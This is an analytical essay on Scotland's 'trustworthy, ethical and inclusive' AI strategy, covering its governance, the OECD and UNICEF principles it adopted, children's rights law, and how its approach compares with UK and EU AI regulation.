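# Scotland's "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive" AI agenda: its sources, its meaning and its delivery

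## What Scotland meant by "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive" AI

In March 2021 the Scottish Government published Scotland's first national strategy for artificial intelligence. Its vision was for Scotland to become a leader in developing and using "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive" AI, and the three adjectives were also its subtitle. The Scottish AI Alliance, a partnership between the government and The Data Lab (Scotland's publicly supported innovation centre for data and AI), delivered the strategy over five years and finished its work in March 2026. A second strategy now covers the years to 2031.

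### Who wrote the strategy and who carried it out

In 2019, ministers promised a strategy. The acknowledgements in the Scottish Government's *Artificial intelligence strategy* credit four officials and three people from The Data Lab, working with a steering committee under Kate Forbes, then finance secretary. The committee included representatives of Accenture, Dell, the trade unions, the councils and the voluntary sector. Five working groups also contributed. The group on ethics and regulation included the philosopher Shannon Vallor, the Scotland director of the Open Rights Group (which campaigns on digital rights) and an officer from the UK's data protection regulator. Democratic Society, which specialises in public participation, ran an engagement programme, and the government also held a public consultation.

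The division of powers largely explains why the result was a strategy rather than a bill. Legislation on AI is mostly a matter for the UK Parliament, as the Scottish technology news outlet FutureScot noted in its report on a Holyrood debate about regulation. In its action plan, the Scottish Government undertook to identify the levers it did have. It named funding and procurement, and also referred to where it would need to "influence nationally and internationally". It could buy, fund and persuade but forbid little, so much depended on whether the vision was persuasive.

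The plan for the Alliance had four "Circles". A Leadership Circle would oversee the work and report directly to ministers, a Delivery Circle would do most of it, a Community Circle would bring in anyone with an interest, and a Support Circle of government and Data Lab staff would handle administration. Ministers kept formal accountability and appointed the chair. The first chair, Gillian Docherty, was also chief executive of The Data Lab. The journalist Ross Kelly reported that the Leadership Circle first met on 7 June 2021. Catriona Campbell of the accountancy firm EY replaced Docherty after two years, as the Alliance announced in *Catriona Campbell from EY announced as new chair*. A later Governance Group, announced in *SAIA Announce New Governance Group*, had members from the law firm DLA Piper and from Google DeepMind.

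### The three words

The Alliance explained each word in a sentence or two on its web page *Empowering People*. Trustworthy AI "must be transparent", so that people can observe how it feeds into an organisation's decisions, and it "must be disclosed", so that they know when AI is at work in their lives. Both conditions concern what people can see, not whether the system works. An agency could publish everything about a tool that gets a third of its cases wrong and still meet this definition, which is odd, since trust in a surgeon or a bridge depends mostly on performance. The 2021 strategy covered this gap by adopting principles from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that also include robustness, safety and accountability, but the Alliance's short version left those out.

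The Scottish AI Alliance defines ethical AI as AI that "respects and supports the values of a progressive, fair and equal Scotland". This standard is national and political. It does not mention harm, consent or rights, and many Scottish voters would not call their own values progressive. The closest it comes to detailed content is the National Performance Framework, a statement of national goals that the Scottish Government reprinted in the strategy. The framework describes a society that treats people with "kindness, dignity and compassion", respects the rule of law and acts openly. Borrowing it had some merit, because officials did not have to invent a moral code for AI and the one they used already had a place in Scottish government.

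The Alliance also said that ethical AI should help make Scotland fairer, greener, more outward-looking and more prosperous, which are the four national aims attached to the 2021 vision. Its definition of "ethical" therefore includes prosperity. The definition's biggest weakness is probably that it has no rule for cases where the more profitable system is less fair.

Inclusive AI "includes everyone from across the diverse cultures and communities" of Scotland, but this definition leaves unclear what people are included in. The Scottish Government had been more specific in 2021, writing that everyone should "contribute to and benefit from" AI. The Alliance's aims reflected both goals. It set out to reach marginalised groups through voluntary organisations, work with unions, and develop a way for people to influence decisions about AI.

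The three terms overlap considerably. A system that works badly for one ethnic group is not inclusive, and it also fails to be "equal", which is part of the meaning of "ethical". Openness is the core of "trustworthy" and is also among the national values behind "ethical". Taking part in decisions is the only demand clearly unique to "inclusive".

A project described in the strategy helps to distinguish the three terms. Public-sector analysts had built a prototype that tracked opinion in social media comments about social security benefits, and the Scottish Government reported that the trial went well enough to continue. Hypothetically, if an agency ran such a tool without telling anyone, it would fail the test of trustworthiness, however harmless the purpose. If the agency announced the tool but used it to single out claimants who complained, it would have met the duty of disclosure, and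 only "ethical", with its appeal to dignity and fairness, would rule the practice out. If it announced the tool, removed names and treated the results as the views of claimants in general, it would leave out people who are not online, and perhaps those whose Scots or Gaelic the software misread. "Inclusive" would require the agency to find other ways of asking them.

So the three words do cover different failures, but they set no threshold, and nobody has the job of judging whether a system has crossed one. For redress, the 2021 roadmap proposed only an advocacy and recourse service in later years, "if appropriate".

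### The argument from trust to growth

The 2021 strategy had a commercial case for these values as well as a moral one. Its parts are scattered over several chapters, but together they make an argument:

1. People will not accept AI that they distrust.
2. Published principles, applied from design through to use, earn trust.
3. Trust and a reputation for ethics attract business.
4. So values and growth support each other.

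This account is a close reconstruction. In the foreword, Forbes called a foundation for public trust "essential if we are to realise AI's potential benefits". The Scottish Government wrote that the principles would create a "chain of trust" and strengthen Scotland's reputation as "an ethical place to do business".

The claim about acceptance is too strong. Forbes's foreword cited a finding that 44% of companies worldwide had deployed AI or were about to, up from 25% two years earlier, and these companies had not waited for anyone to set principles. The Scottish AI Alliance's (2026) closing report described AI spreading into everyday life while many people had no real understanding of it. *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031* (Scottish Government, 2026) put the share of businesses using AI at 30.7% and pointed to leaders who lacked confidence that they could adopt it safely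 and effectively, so public distrust is not the obvious constraint on Scottish firms.

There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that distrust can harden into political resistance. *We need to take the public with us on AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported a speech that Hannah Mary Goodlad, the public finance minister, gave that November after 6,000 people protested in Edinburgh amid a backlash against AI datacentres. Goodlad called people "rightfully concerned", blamed some of the feeling on misinformation, and promised that Scotland would do AI "in our way". (The Scottish Government had said in 2021 that AI should be adopted "on our terms".) But the 2021 principles addressed only part of the protesters' distrust, because transparency about how an algorithm reaches a decision does little for someone who objects to a datacentre.

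The claim that published principles earn trust is the least supported step. A principle gives people a reason for trust only if they have heard of it and can see organisations keeping to it. The Scottish AI Alliance later came close to this view, writing that trust "is earned through transparency and dialogue". The Alliance's *Advancing AI for Scotland* (2024), a mid-term review, found limited Scottish data on public attitudes to AI's risks, inferred that Scots probably thought much as people did elsewhere, and suggested an "AI Trust Index". Nearly three years in, Scotland therefore had no good baseline for checking whether its principles had earned any trust.

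Enforcement was also uneven. In January 2026 a committee of the Scottish Parliament asked that stakeholders be required to show how they had put an ethical framework into practice. Lochhead (2026), replying as business minister, offered a framework for public bodies and pointed to the compulsory public register of public-sector AI systems. Stakeholders outside the public sector would be "encouraged" to draw on both.

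The evidence that ethics attracts business consists mostly of plans. The 2024 review identified scope "to make more of our values-based approach" in Scotland's brand and its pitch to investors, which suggests that the approach had not yet brought in much. Two years later, the Scottish Government's hoped-for outcomes for 2031 included others viewing responsible AI as "a competitive strength" of Scotland. Investment in AI did grow by 35% a year between 2020 and 2024, according to the Scottish Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, but nothing links that growth to ethics. The 2026 strategy makes a stronger argument, that firms aligned with international standards keep their access to important markets. But that benefit comes from complying with rules made elsewhere and has little to do with Scotland's reputation for ethics.

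The 2021 text supports reading ethics as either an end in itself or a selling point. It commits the government to children's rights, which have no obvious commercial payoff, and it presents wide participation as a matter of belief. But in its argument that trust leads to growth, ethics is a means. If investors care more about cheap power or computing capacity, that argument gives no reason to keep a value that costs money. At most, it shows that values and growth often support the same choices, and it leaves open which should take priority when they conflict.

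### From vision to remit

In June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Richard Lochhead, the minister responsible for AI, commissioned an "independent review" of what Scotland needed to do. This was the vision's first formal test. The reviewers, supported by government officials, were volunteers from the Alliance's own Leadership Group. That group, in the review's words, "leads on delivery of the Strategy", so the review was a self-assessment, however candid. The reviewers also examined the evidence through the lenses of "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive", so they did not really question the vision itself. Their first recommendation, in January 2024, was to keep it unchanged.

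Ministers accepted the recommendations but shifted the emphasis. Lochhead (2024) emphasised business support, skills and technology infrastructure, and described the national goal as leadership in "safe and productive AI". The wording had begun to shift from "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive", although one paraphrase in a foreword proves little and Lochhead also insisted that people must remain central. In the same publication, Campbell announced a renewed mission for the Alliance and said that its impact reports would replace the annual State of AI reports, through which ministers had promised to account for progress.

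The larger change came with the 2026 strategy, whose stated purpose is to use AI to drive "responsible and inclusive growth" and to make a positive difference throughout society. The action plan shortens "responsible and inclusive growth" to "responsible growth". Growth was one of the expected benefits in 2021 but is now the goal, and the values that then formed the vision now describe the kind of growth wanted. The launch announcement, the Scottish Government's *Harnessing the benefits of AI*, leads with "economic growth and prosperity" and an estimate that AI could be worth £23 billion to the Scottish economy by 2035.

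The three values survive mainly in the remit of a new Expert Advisory Board, which is to ensure that the programmes of AI Scotland, the national body of work that delivers the strategy, "uphold Scotland's trusted, ethical, inclusive and values-led approach to AI". "Trustworthy" has become "trusted", perhaps by accident, though a system can be trusted without deserving it. There are other safeguards. The Scottish Government states that its purpose "demands an ethical approach", and the ten actions due by the end of March 2027 include a nationwide programme to hear public concerns and a framework for the safe use of AI in health and social care. Most of the other eight concern adoption, company growth, datacentres and access to data.

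In the Alliance's closing report, Steph Wright of The Data Lab and Jeremy Darot, the government's head of AI and data science, who had run the Alliance, wrote that a values-led mission had turned into a programme about adoption, scale and economic potential. They called this "not a rejection of ethics, but a reordering of priorities", and attributed it to global pressures, political cycles and the urge to compete. They added that whenever anyone speaks of growth, the question should be "for whom?" Forbes and Lochhead, introducing the new strategy for the Scottish Government, maintained that "progress and safeguards can go hand in hand".

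Wright and Darot also held that ambition and ethics are "mutually reinforcing". Any disagreement is about which comes first, and "reordering" seems accurate. The Scottish Government more or less concedes this when it says that the new strategy keeps the three principles "while adding a stronger focus on economic growth".

Much therefore depends on the board, and its design raises doubts. The Scottish Government plans to fill it with AI champions from key sectors and regions, business leaders and technical experts. It does not mention places for unions, charities or specialists in ethics, all of whom helped to write the 2021 strategy. It also intends the industry champions to report to the board, so some may report to a body they sit on.

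No announcement of the board's members had come to light by early December 2026, though ministers may have appointed some, and their own deadline is not until the end of March 2027. An election in May also brought in new ministers. The business side of AI Scotland has started, however. *Two new AI initiatives for business launched in the Highlands* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported in September that Highlands and Islands Enterprise, the region's development agency, was running an adoption programme and a mentoring service under the AI Scotland name.

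## The outside principles: OECD, UNICEF and children's rights

The Alliance defined "trustworthy", "ethical" and "inclusive" in little detail, and most of the detail came from elsewhere. In the 2021 strategy, the Scottish Government adopted five general principles from the OECD and nine requirements about children from UNICEF, the UN children's agency. It also referred to a forthcoming law that would make the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (UNCRC) part of Scots law. Only that law would be legally binding, and it took effect more than three years after the strategy.

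### The five OECD principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applies to "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in a system's life, including organisations that merely operate it. A school that buys a tool therefore counts, as does the firm that built it. The Scottish Government gave each principle in a single sentence. In practice they come to this:

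1. AI should benefit people and the planet. Builders and users should be able to say who gains from a system, and the OECD's examples include reducing inequality.
2. AI should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity, with safeguards such as human intervention. An agency that ranks applications by algorithm would need an official who can overrule the ranking.
3. People should be able to understand results that AI produces and to challenge them. The operator has to tell them that AI is in use and give them enough information to object.
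4. Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives. Testing before launch is not enough, because risks need continual assessment.
5. Those who develop, deploy or operate a system should answer for its proper functioning. That means keeping records good enough to trace an error to its source.

Principle 2 is the main principle on human rights. The OECD's full text of it covers non-discrimination, dignity, privacy, data protection and labour rights, among others, but does not mention children. The Scottish wording is narrower in that it refers to how systems are "designed", whereas the OECD expects respect for rights throughout a system's life. If a council bought a well-designed tool and used it oppressively, a complaint under the Scottish wording would have to rely on one of the other principles.

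The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023 to make clear that it included generative AI, and revised its AI Principles in May 2024. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, compared the old and new texts. Principle 2, formerly "Human-centred values and fairness", now has human rights in its title and covers misinformation, deliberate misuse and uses the designers never intended. Principle 4 gained a provision that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD also moved risk management from the principle on safety to the one on accountability, which makes particular organisations more clearly accountable for it.

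A smaller edit matters to anyone contesting a decision. The 2019 text tied plain, easy-to-understand information about a system's reasoning to the ability to challenge a result. In the current text that information serves understanding, and AI actors need provide it only "where feasible and useful". A separate clause still calls for information that lets people mount a challenge, but without the requirement that it be plain. (Giardini and Fritz describe this change the other way round.)

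### UNICEF's nine requirements and their later versions

The 2021 strategy cites a draft of UNICEF's *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020) in footnote 30. UNICEF argued for separate guidance on the grounds that children are less able to understand what AI does with them and have fewer ways to object. Many children are affected by systems they never use, such as an algorithm that helps to decide their family's housing application. UNICEF consulted almost 250 children in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States.

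The guidance rests on three aims drawn from the UNCRC: protecting children, providing fairly for their needs, and letting them participate. UNICEF applied all three across the nine requirements and did not sort them, but most belong chiefly under one aim:

- Protection covers fairness and non-discrimination, data and privacy, safety, and transparency with accountability. UNICEF put the last of these in a child's voice: "I need to know how AI impacts me."
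- Provision covers support for children's development and well-being, and preparing them for present and future AI.
- Participation covers the inclusion of children, both as users whom a system must suit and as people with a say in making it.
- The other two requirements support all three aims. Governments and businesses should know about children's rights, and should create an environment in which child-centred AI is possible.

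The UNICEF guidance overlaps considerably with the OECD principles but requires more at the design stage. A developer could satisfy the OECD's call for robustness by testing a system on adults, while under UNICEF's approach the developer would also have to consider whether it works for a seven-year-old, and preferably consult children of that age.

UNICEF published version 2.0 in 2021, after consultation, and kept the nine requirements. Version 3.0, *Guidance on AI and children*, which UNICEF dates to December 2025, has ten and moves towards rules and enforcement. The first is now regulation, oversight and compliance, which previously had no requirement of their own. Safety has risen from fifth to second, and development and well-being, which now includes the child's best interests, has dropped from first to seventh, though the order may not be a ranking. The old requirement that governments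 and businesses know about children's rights seems to have become one that they respect those rights in practice. UNICEF also added material on AI companions, sexual abuse images made with AI, child labour in the supply chain, and environmental harm.

Scotland's official list, published online by the Scottish AI Alliance as *The Principles for AI in Scotland*, still repeated the 2021 wording, with nine requirements and the older OECD summary. The Alliance's project with children used version 2.0, so some of the practice was more up to date than the list.

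### "Guided by", "adopt" and "consider"

The Scottish Government wrote that it would be "guided by" the OECD principles. It is hard to think of a decision that would clearly breach this. Suppose an agency bought a system and the supplier refused to disclose how it worked. The agency could say that it had weighed transparency against cost and that the principles had guided it. Only ignoring the principles altogether would break the promise, and an outsider could rarely prove that. The promise also came only from the government, not from councils or health boards.

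The OECD's AI principles are set out in a Recommendation, which is not legally binding, though countries that sign up are expected to do their best to implement it. The UK, as an OECD member, had signed up two years earlier, so in formal terms Scotland was volunteering for something the UK had already accepted.

The government used a stronger verb, "adopt", for UNICEF's guidance. On its own, this would have had some force, since a department that launched an AI service for teenagers with no check on their safety would plainly have broken a policy it had adopted. But the government then wrote that it would "consider" the nine requirements in its work. This removes most of that force, because an official who reads the privacy requirement, rejects it and notes the reason has considered it.

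The word "consider" may simply have been honest, because nobody could have complied with UNICEF's guidance to the letter. The guidance was a working draft, for whose errors UNICEF accepted no responsibility, and it said it had to stay high-level so that others could adapt it. Adopting it made clear that children mattered, but left it much less clear what anyone had to do. The Alliance's Steph Wright nevertheless wrote in a foreword for the charity Children's Parliament (2026) that adopting the guidance had made "clear commitments to children".

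The promise to review the principles "regularly" was the easiest for an outsider to test. The web page did not change even after the OECD rewrote its own text, which suggests that any review had little effect.

### How children's rights became law

The UK ratified the UNCRC in 1991, but UK courts do not enforce a treaty until a legislature has put it into domestic law. The Scottish Parliament voted unanimously to do so in March 2021, the month the AI strategy was published. The Scottish Government wrote in the strategy that Scotland would become the first devolved nation in the world to incorporate the convention directly.

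The UK Government's law officers referred the bill to the UK Supreme Court, which held in October 2021 that parts of it were beyond the Scottish Parliament's powers. The merits of children's rights were not in dispute. The bill would have imposed duties on public bodies even when acting under Acts of the UK Parliament, and would have let courts strike down some of those Acts. The Scotland Act 1998, which created the Scottish Parliament, preserves the UK Parliament's full power to make laws for Scotland, and the judges held that the bill would limit that power.

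Ministers narrowed the bill, and the Scottish Parliament passed the new version in December 2023. It became the UNCRC (Incorporation) (Scotland) Act 2024 and came into force on 16 July 2024 (Yuen, 2026, *External review of Scottish Government Child Rights and Wellbeing Impact Assessments (CRWIAs)*). The five-year AI strategy had therefore run for almost forty months before the UNCRC was part of Scots law and could back the strategy's commitments to children.

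Under the Act, a public authority acts unlawfully if it breaches the incorporated UNCRC requirements while carrying out devolved functions that come from Acts of the Scottish Parliament, regulations made under those Acts, or common law. The duty also covers companies and charities when they perform public functions of this kind. It does not cover functions that come from Acts of the UK Parliament, even on devolved subjects such as education. This gap is large because much of Scotland's law on children is older than the Scottish Parliament, which has existed only since 1999.

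Where the duty applies, a child can bring a case or rely on these rights in a case already under way. The court can grant any remedy within its powers that it considers just and appropriate, such as overturning a decision, ordering a practice to stop or, where necessary, awarding damages. Scotland's children's commissioner can also bring or join a case, which helps because few children can hire a lawyer.

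The Act also puts duties on ministers that apply whether or not anyone sues. The Scottish Government's *First Children's Rights Scheme* explains that ministers must make a Children's Rights Scheme, and the government's *Proposal for First Children's Rights Scheme* adds that they must review it and report on progress regularly. They must also assess how major policies would affect children's rights.

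### A biased reading tool

Suppose a council buys software that scores pupils as they read aloud. It marks down children who stammer or are new to English, and teachers use the scores to sort each class into reading groups.

The tool discriminates, contrary to OECD principle 2, and if nobody checked its results after launch, the council has also neglected principle 4. Under the principles, parents should have been told that software produced the score and how to contest it, and the council and the supplier should each answer for their part. But a parent could take a complaint based on the principles only to the council, because no court or regulator in Scotland enforces them as such.

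UNICEF's guidance would have been most useful before the purchase. Its requirements on fairness and inclusion suggest testing the tool with children who stammer, which would probably have exposed the problem. Children have raised this worry themselves. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in school education*, the Scottish Government's assessment of how its guidelines for schools affect children's rights, drew on research with 87 children aged 7 to 11, who feared that AI would not meet diverse learning needs, especially those of neurodivergent pupils. Once the harm is done, though, the UNICEF guidance gives the family no more means of redress than the OECD principles do.

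Whether a child could sue over biased software under the 2024 Act depends on what the council was using it for. Councils deliver school education under the Education (Scotland) Act 1980, an Act of the UK Parliament. If sorting pupils into reading groups is part of that function, as seems likely, the duty to comply with the UNCRC does not apply and the child could not sue under the 2024 Act. If the council used the same scores to decide which pupils get extra help, it would probably be acting under the Education (Additional Support for Learning) (Scotland) Act 2004, which the Scottish Parliament passed. In that case the duty would apply and the child could sue.

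Care services are similarly divided. Councils' main duties to children in need come from the Children (Scotland) Act 1995, also a Westminster statute, so a biased tool for allocating family support could also fall outside the UNCRC duty. In any of these cases, families may have claims under UK equality or data protection law.

Even where the duty applies, the family would have to prove its case. It could rely on Article 2 of the UNCRC, which prohibits discrimination, and Article 23, which covers disabled children. The council might answer that a teacher had reviewed every score. The case would then depend largely on how the tool performed for different groups of pupils, and the supplier may hold the only data. If the supplier followed the OECD's advice on traceability, the records should exist, so the voluntary principles can affect whether there is evidence to bring to court.

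The Act has influenced policy on AI in schools without a court case. Officials tested the draft guidelines against the UNCRC and changed them after hearing from children's organisations. They added an answer on what to do if a child objects to using AI, strengthened the references to the UNCRC, and removed mentions of chatbots after the children's commissioner raised concerns. But the guidelines are not statutory, and schools deal with a child's objection under their own policies.

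The assessment was rather generous to the guidelines. It listed twelve UNCRC articles that they would affect positively and none that they would affect negatively, and it found no gaps in the evidence that would prevent a judgement. One of its sources was an audit of five generative AI tools used in UK education, which reported opaque data practices, commercial exploitation and little involvement of children in design. 5Rights, the children's digital rights charity that co-produced the audit, says in *Better EdTech Futures* that the audit was one of only four pieces of evidence behind the assessment. The two findings are compatible, because officials were judging the guidelines and not the tools. But schools may ignore the guidelines, so even good ones offer children weak protection against the problems the audit found.

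### What the 2026 strategy kept

It is fair to say that using UNICEF's guidance set Scotland apart internationally in 2021. When UNICEF reviewed 19 national AI strategies for its 2020 draft, it found their engagement with children's issues "immature", and specific mentions of children's rights were mostly limited to education, health and privacy. UNICEF's *AI for children* later described most strategies' references to children as cursory. Scotland's strategy was unusual in reproducing all nine of the guidance's requirements. Other governments and businesses also took the guidance seriously, and UNICEF published eight case studies of those that piloted it and reported the results. UNICEF's review predates Scotland's strategy, so it cannot show whether other countries have since caught up.

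Scotland's 2026 strategy does little to preserve whatever distinction the country had on children's rights. Neither UNICEF nor the UNCRC appears in its foreword, case for change, list of ten key actions, action plan or footnotes. The action plan lists seven risks from AI, including gender inequality and pressure on renewable energy, but none concerns children. The acknowledgements name no children's organisation.

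The OECD principles fared much better. The Scottish Government reaffirmed its commitment to them, repeated the 2021 phrase "chain of trust", and now wants the UK Government to write the principles into law. One of its intended outcomes for 2031 is governance aligned with them.

The action plan includes young people under the heading "Prepared young people", as learners who need skills for "an AI-enabled world". Preparing children for AI is one of UNICEF's nine requirements, and the one closest to the new strategy's economic purpose. UNICEF had criticised the same approach in other countries' strategies, which most often mentioned children as future workers.

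The government must still obey the 2024 Act, and it has promised impact assessments covering human rights as its AI policies develop. Children have more legal protection than they did when the 2021 strategy promised to adopt UNICEF's guidance. The omission matters most where the Act does not apply, including much of what happens in a classroom, because a voluntary commitment could have covered those areas without a change in the law.

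## How the approach compares with UK and EU rules

### What Scotland can legislate on

The Scotland Act 1998 lists the matters reserved to the UK Parliament and leaves everything else to the Scottish Parliament. AI is not on the list, so in principle the Scottish Parliament could pass a law about it. But most of the law that could be used to control AI is reserved: data protection, most of equality law, consumer protection, employment, competition, intellectual property, and product safety, including the rules for medical devices. The devolved subjects are mainly public services, such as the health service, schools, policing, social care and housing.

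When a law affects both reserved and devolved matters, the courts look at its purpose, taking its effects into account. A Scottish Act that required every AI product to pass a bias test before sale would very probably fail, because its purpose would be to set product standards, but one that required health boards to publish a list of their AI tools would probably survive. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020 is a precedent in policing. It created a watchdog and a statutory code for the police's use of biometric data, including images of faces.

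The 2021 principles did not use this power, which left funding and procurement as the main means of influence. A supplier in London or California that agrees in a contract to disclose its error rates has to do so, even though no Scottish law could require it. But an Edinburgh bank that uses AI to refuse loans answers to UK regulators and can ignore the Scottish principles.

### The UK relies on existing regulators

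In March 2023 the UK Government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, with five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. The government asked existing regulators to apply these principles in their own fields but gave them no new powers. The principles were not statutory. Ministers expected to introduce a legal duty for regulators to have "due regard" to them later, but no such law followed.

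The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the UK Government, focused on growth. It made 50 recommendations on computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. In evidence to Parliament, the consultancy Handley Gill pointed out that ministers had accepted most of the recommendations in full, and that neither the plan nor the official response mentioned human rights.

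The Scottish AI Alliance's *Our Response to the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* acknowledged that UK decisions would significantly affect Scotland. Catriona Campbell, the chair, called the announcement "a pivotal moment" and hoped it would keep talent in Scotland, improve infrastructure such as datacentres, and let smaller organisations compete. Her opening comment focused on growth and access and did not mention trust or rights. Four other members of the governance group also contributed, all as individuals, so the Alliance itself took no position on whether the plan was trustworthy, ethical or inclusive. That seems a missed opportunity for an organisation founded to promote those values, though a partnership that is half government may have had little room to criticise another government. Scotland did get some of what Campbell hoped for. The 2026 strategy plans around an AI Growth Zone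 in Lanarkshire, a kind of datacentre site that the action plan introduced.

UK ministers have come close to legislating on AI and then backed away. In January 2025 they agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), from the technology lawyers' society SCL. The consultation had not appeared by that October, and a witness quoted in a UK Parliament transcript expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems already in use. In September 2026 a government spokesperson conceded that nobody should assume existing rules "will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The same month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to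 a Commons committee that the "full range of potential interventions" remained open, but gave no preference among them (Narayan, 2026).

The nearest thing to an AI law in progress is a clause that ministers added to a cyber security bill in October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in UK safeguards, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of a power to stop a dangerous system.

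Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has since put international agreement first. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposed four international guardrails, on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further and argued that a UK law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). There is no timetable for an AI bill. Most of this debate concerns the most advanced models and the danger of losing control of them, not the council and hospital software that the Scottish principles were meant for.

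### The case that existing law falls short

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, gives the fullest criticism of the UK approach in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. The committee called the existing law "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but none coordinates the others. The committee also found that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot a fault.

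Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), added that UK law mostly takes effect once a system is in use, and that regulators generally cannot test a system before release or block it. It also said that people struggle to challenge a decision when they do not know that AI played a part in it. The committee wanted a bill with graded duties, bans on some uses, prior approval for other high-risk uses, and a single regulator able to punish wrongdoing. It also warned that a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful.

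The UK Government replied on 20 November, six days after the two-month deadline. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the reply stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. The minister, Narayan, had given the reasoning in February, telling the committee that data protection, human rights and equality law apply in the same way whether a decision comes from AI or from an older statistical method (UK Parliament transcript).

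Narayan was right about liability, but this does not answer the committee's concern. If an algorithm unlawfully turns a woman down for a flat, she has the same rights as if a prejudiced landlord had done so. But she may never learn that there was an algorithm, and the landlord may be unable to explain how it works, which makes evidence harder to get and her rights less useful. The committee's case for compulsory disclosure therefore looks stronger than its case for a new regulator, since ministers could close some of the gaps by giving existing regulators more power.

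### The EU turned guidelines into law

The EU also began with voluntary principles. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, with seven requirements. A year later the group turned these into an assessment list of questions for organisations to ask themselves, such as whether there is a stop button or some other safe way to abort an operation. In 2021 the Scottish Government named both documents as examples of best practice to draw on when advising developers and users.

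The three sets of principles compare as follows:

| Subject | 2021 strategy (from the OECD) | UK white paper, 2023 | EU guidelines, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to society and the planet | Principle 1 | No equivalent | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Rights and fairness | Principle 2 | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Human control | An example under principle 2 | No separate principle | Human agency and oversight |
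| Privacy | Not named in the Scottish wording | Left mainly to data protection law | Privacy and data governance |
| Openness | Principle 3 | Transparency and explainability | Transparency |
| Challenging a result | Principle 3 | Contestability and redress | Part of accountability |
| Safety | Principle 4 | Safety, security and robustness | Technical robustness and safety |
| Responsibility | Principle 5 | Accountability and governance | Accountability |

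The lists of principles overlap heavily because the UK Government based its list on the OECD's. The UK list is the only one with no principle on benefit to society, but unlike the Scottish wording, it has a separate principle on redress. The EU guidelines are the broadest, and their assessment list would have made them the easiest for a council to use. Scotland named them as best practice but adopted the OECD's shorter list, when it arguably should have done the reverse.

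What separates the EU is the AI Act, which became law in 2024 and sorts AI by risk:

- It bans some practices, including social scoring and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- High-risk systems must meet detailed duties. They include AI used in hiring, schools, policing and access to public benefits, as well as AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment.
- Some other systems carry duties of openness. A chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, for instance.
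- Everything else, such as a spam filter, is largely free of new duties.

Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have separate duties, with heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk". Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models that August. The main high-risk duties, the part of the Act most relevant to Scottish public services, are not yet in operation anywhere. They were due in August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and schools, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

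### Mia, the breast-screening AI

Mia is software that reads mammograms, developed by the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies. NHS Grampian, the health board for north-east Scotland, ran it alongside its usual screening of more than 10,000 women, and it flagged 11 cancers that the human readers had missed. But when researchers in Aberdeen tested it on past scans, a software upgrade to the X-ray machines changed its scores so much that it needed a new threshold for recalling women.

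Under the Scottish principles, a woman should know that AI has read her scan and be able to question the result. NHS Grampian should keep checking Mia's accuracy, especially if an upgrade to another machine can affect it. The board and the supplier should each be accountable for their part. If none of this happened, her only recourse under the principles would again be to complain to the body concerned.

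UK law is less explicit about AI but has more force. Mia is a medical device, so its maker must show that it meets safety standards before selling it, and report serious incidents to the medicines and devices regulator. Data protection law requires the health board to explain how it uses patients' data and to assess risky uses in advance, and it would require further safeguards if Mia alone decided who was called back. Under the Equality Act 2010, the board must also consider whether Mia works less well for some groups of women. Courts can enforce this duty, as in 2020, when the Court of Appeal in England held that South Wales Police had breached it by failing to check facial recognition software for bias. A woman whose cancer went undetected through carelessness could also sue for negligence.

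Health is devolved, so Scottish ministers decide what the national screening programme includes. They could bar Mia from every clinic in Scotland or allow it only on strict conditions, but they could not change the standard it must meet to go on sale.

The EU AI Act would not apply to a clinic in Aberdeen. If the maker sold Mia in the EU, however, the Act would class it as high-risk, because such diagnostic software needs an outside assessment under EU device law. From August 2028 the maker would have to manage Mia's risks throughout its development and use, train it on suitable and representative data, keep technical records and design it so that people could oversee it. Hospitals would have to assign trained staff to oversee it, monitor its performance and keep logs.

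The EU's AI Act would not require the hospital to tell the patient that it used AI. The Act's duty to inform people about high-risk AI applies to listed uses, such as hiring and benefits, but not to medical devices. The Scottish principles set a higher standard of disclosure here than the Act does, although EU data protection law would cover part of what the Act omits.

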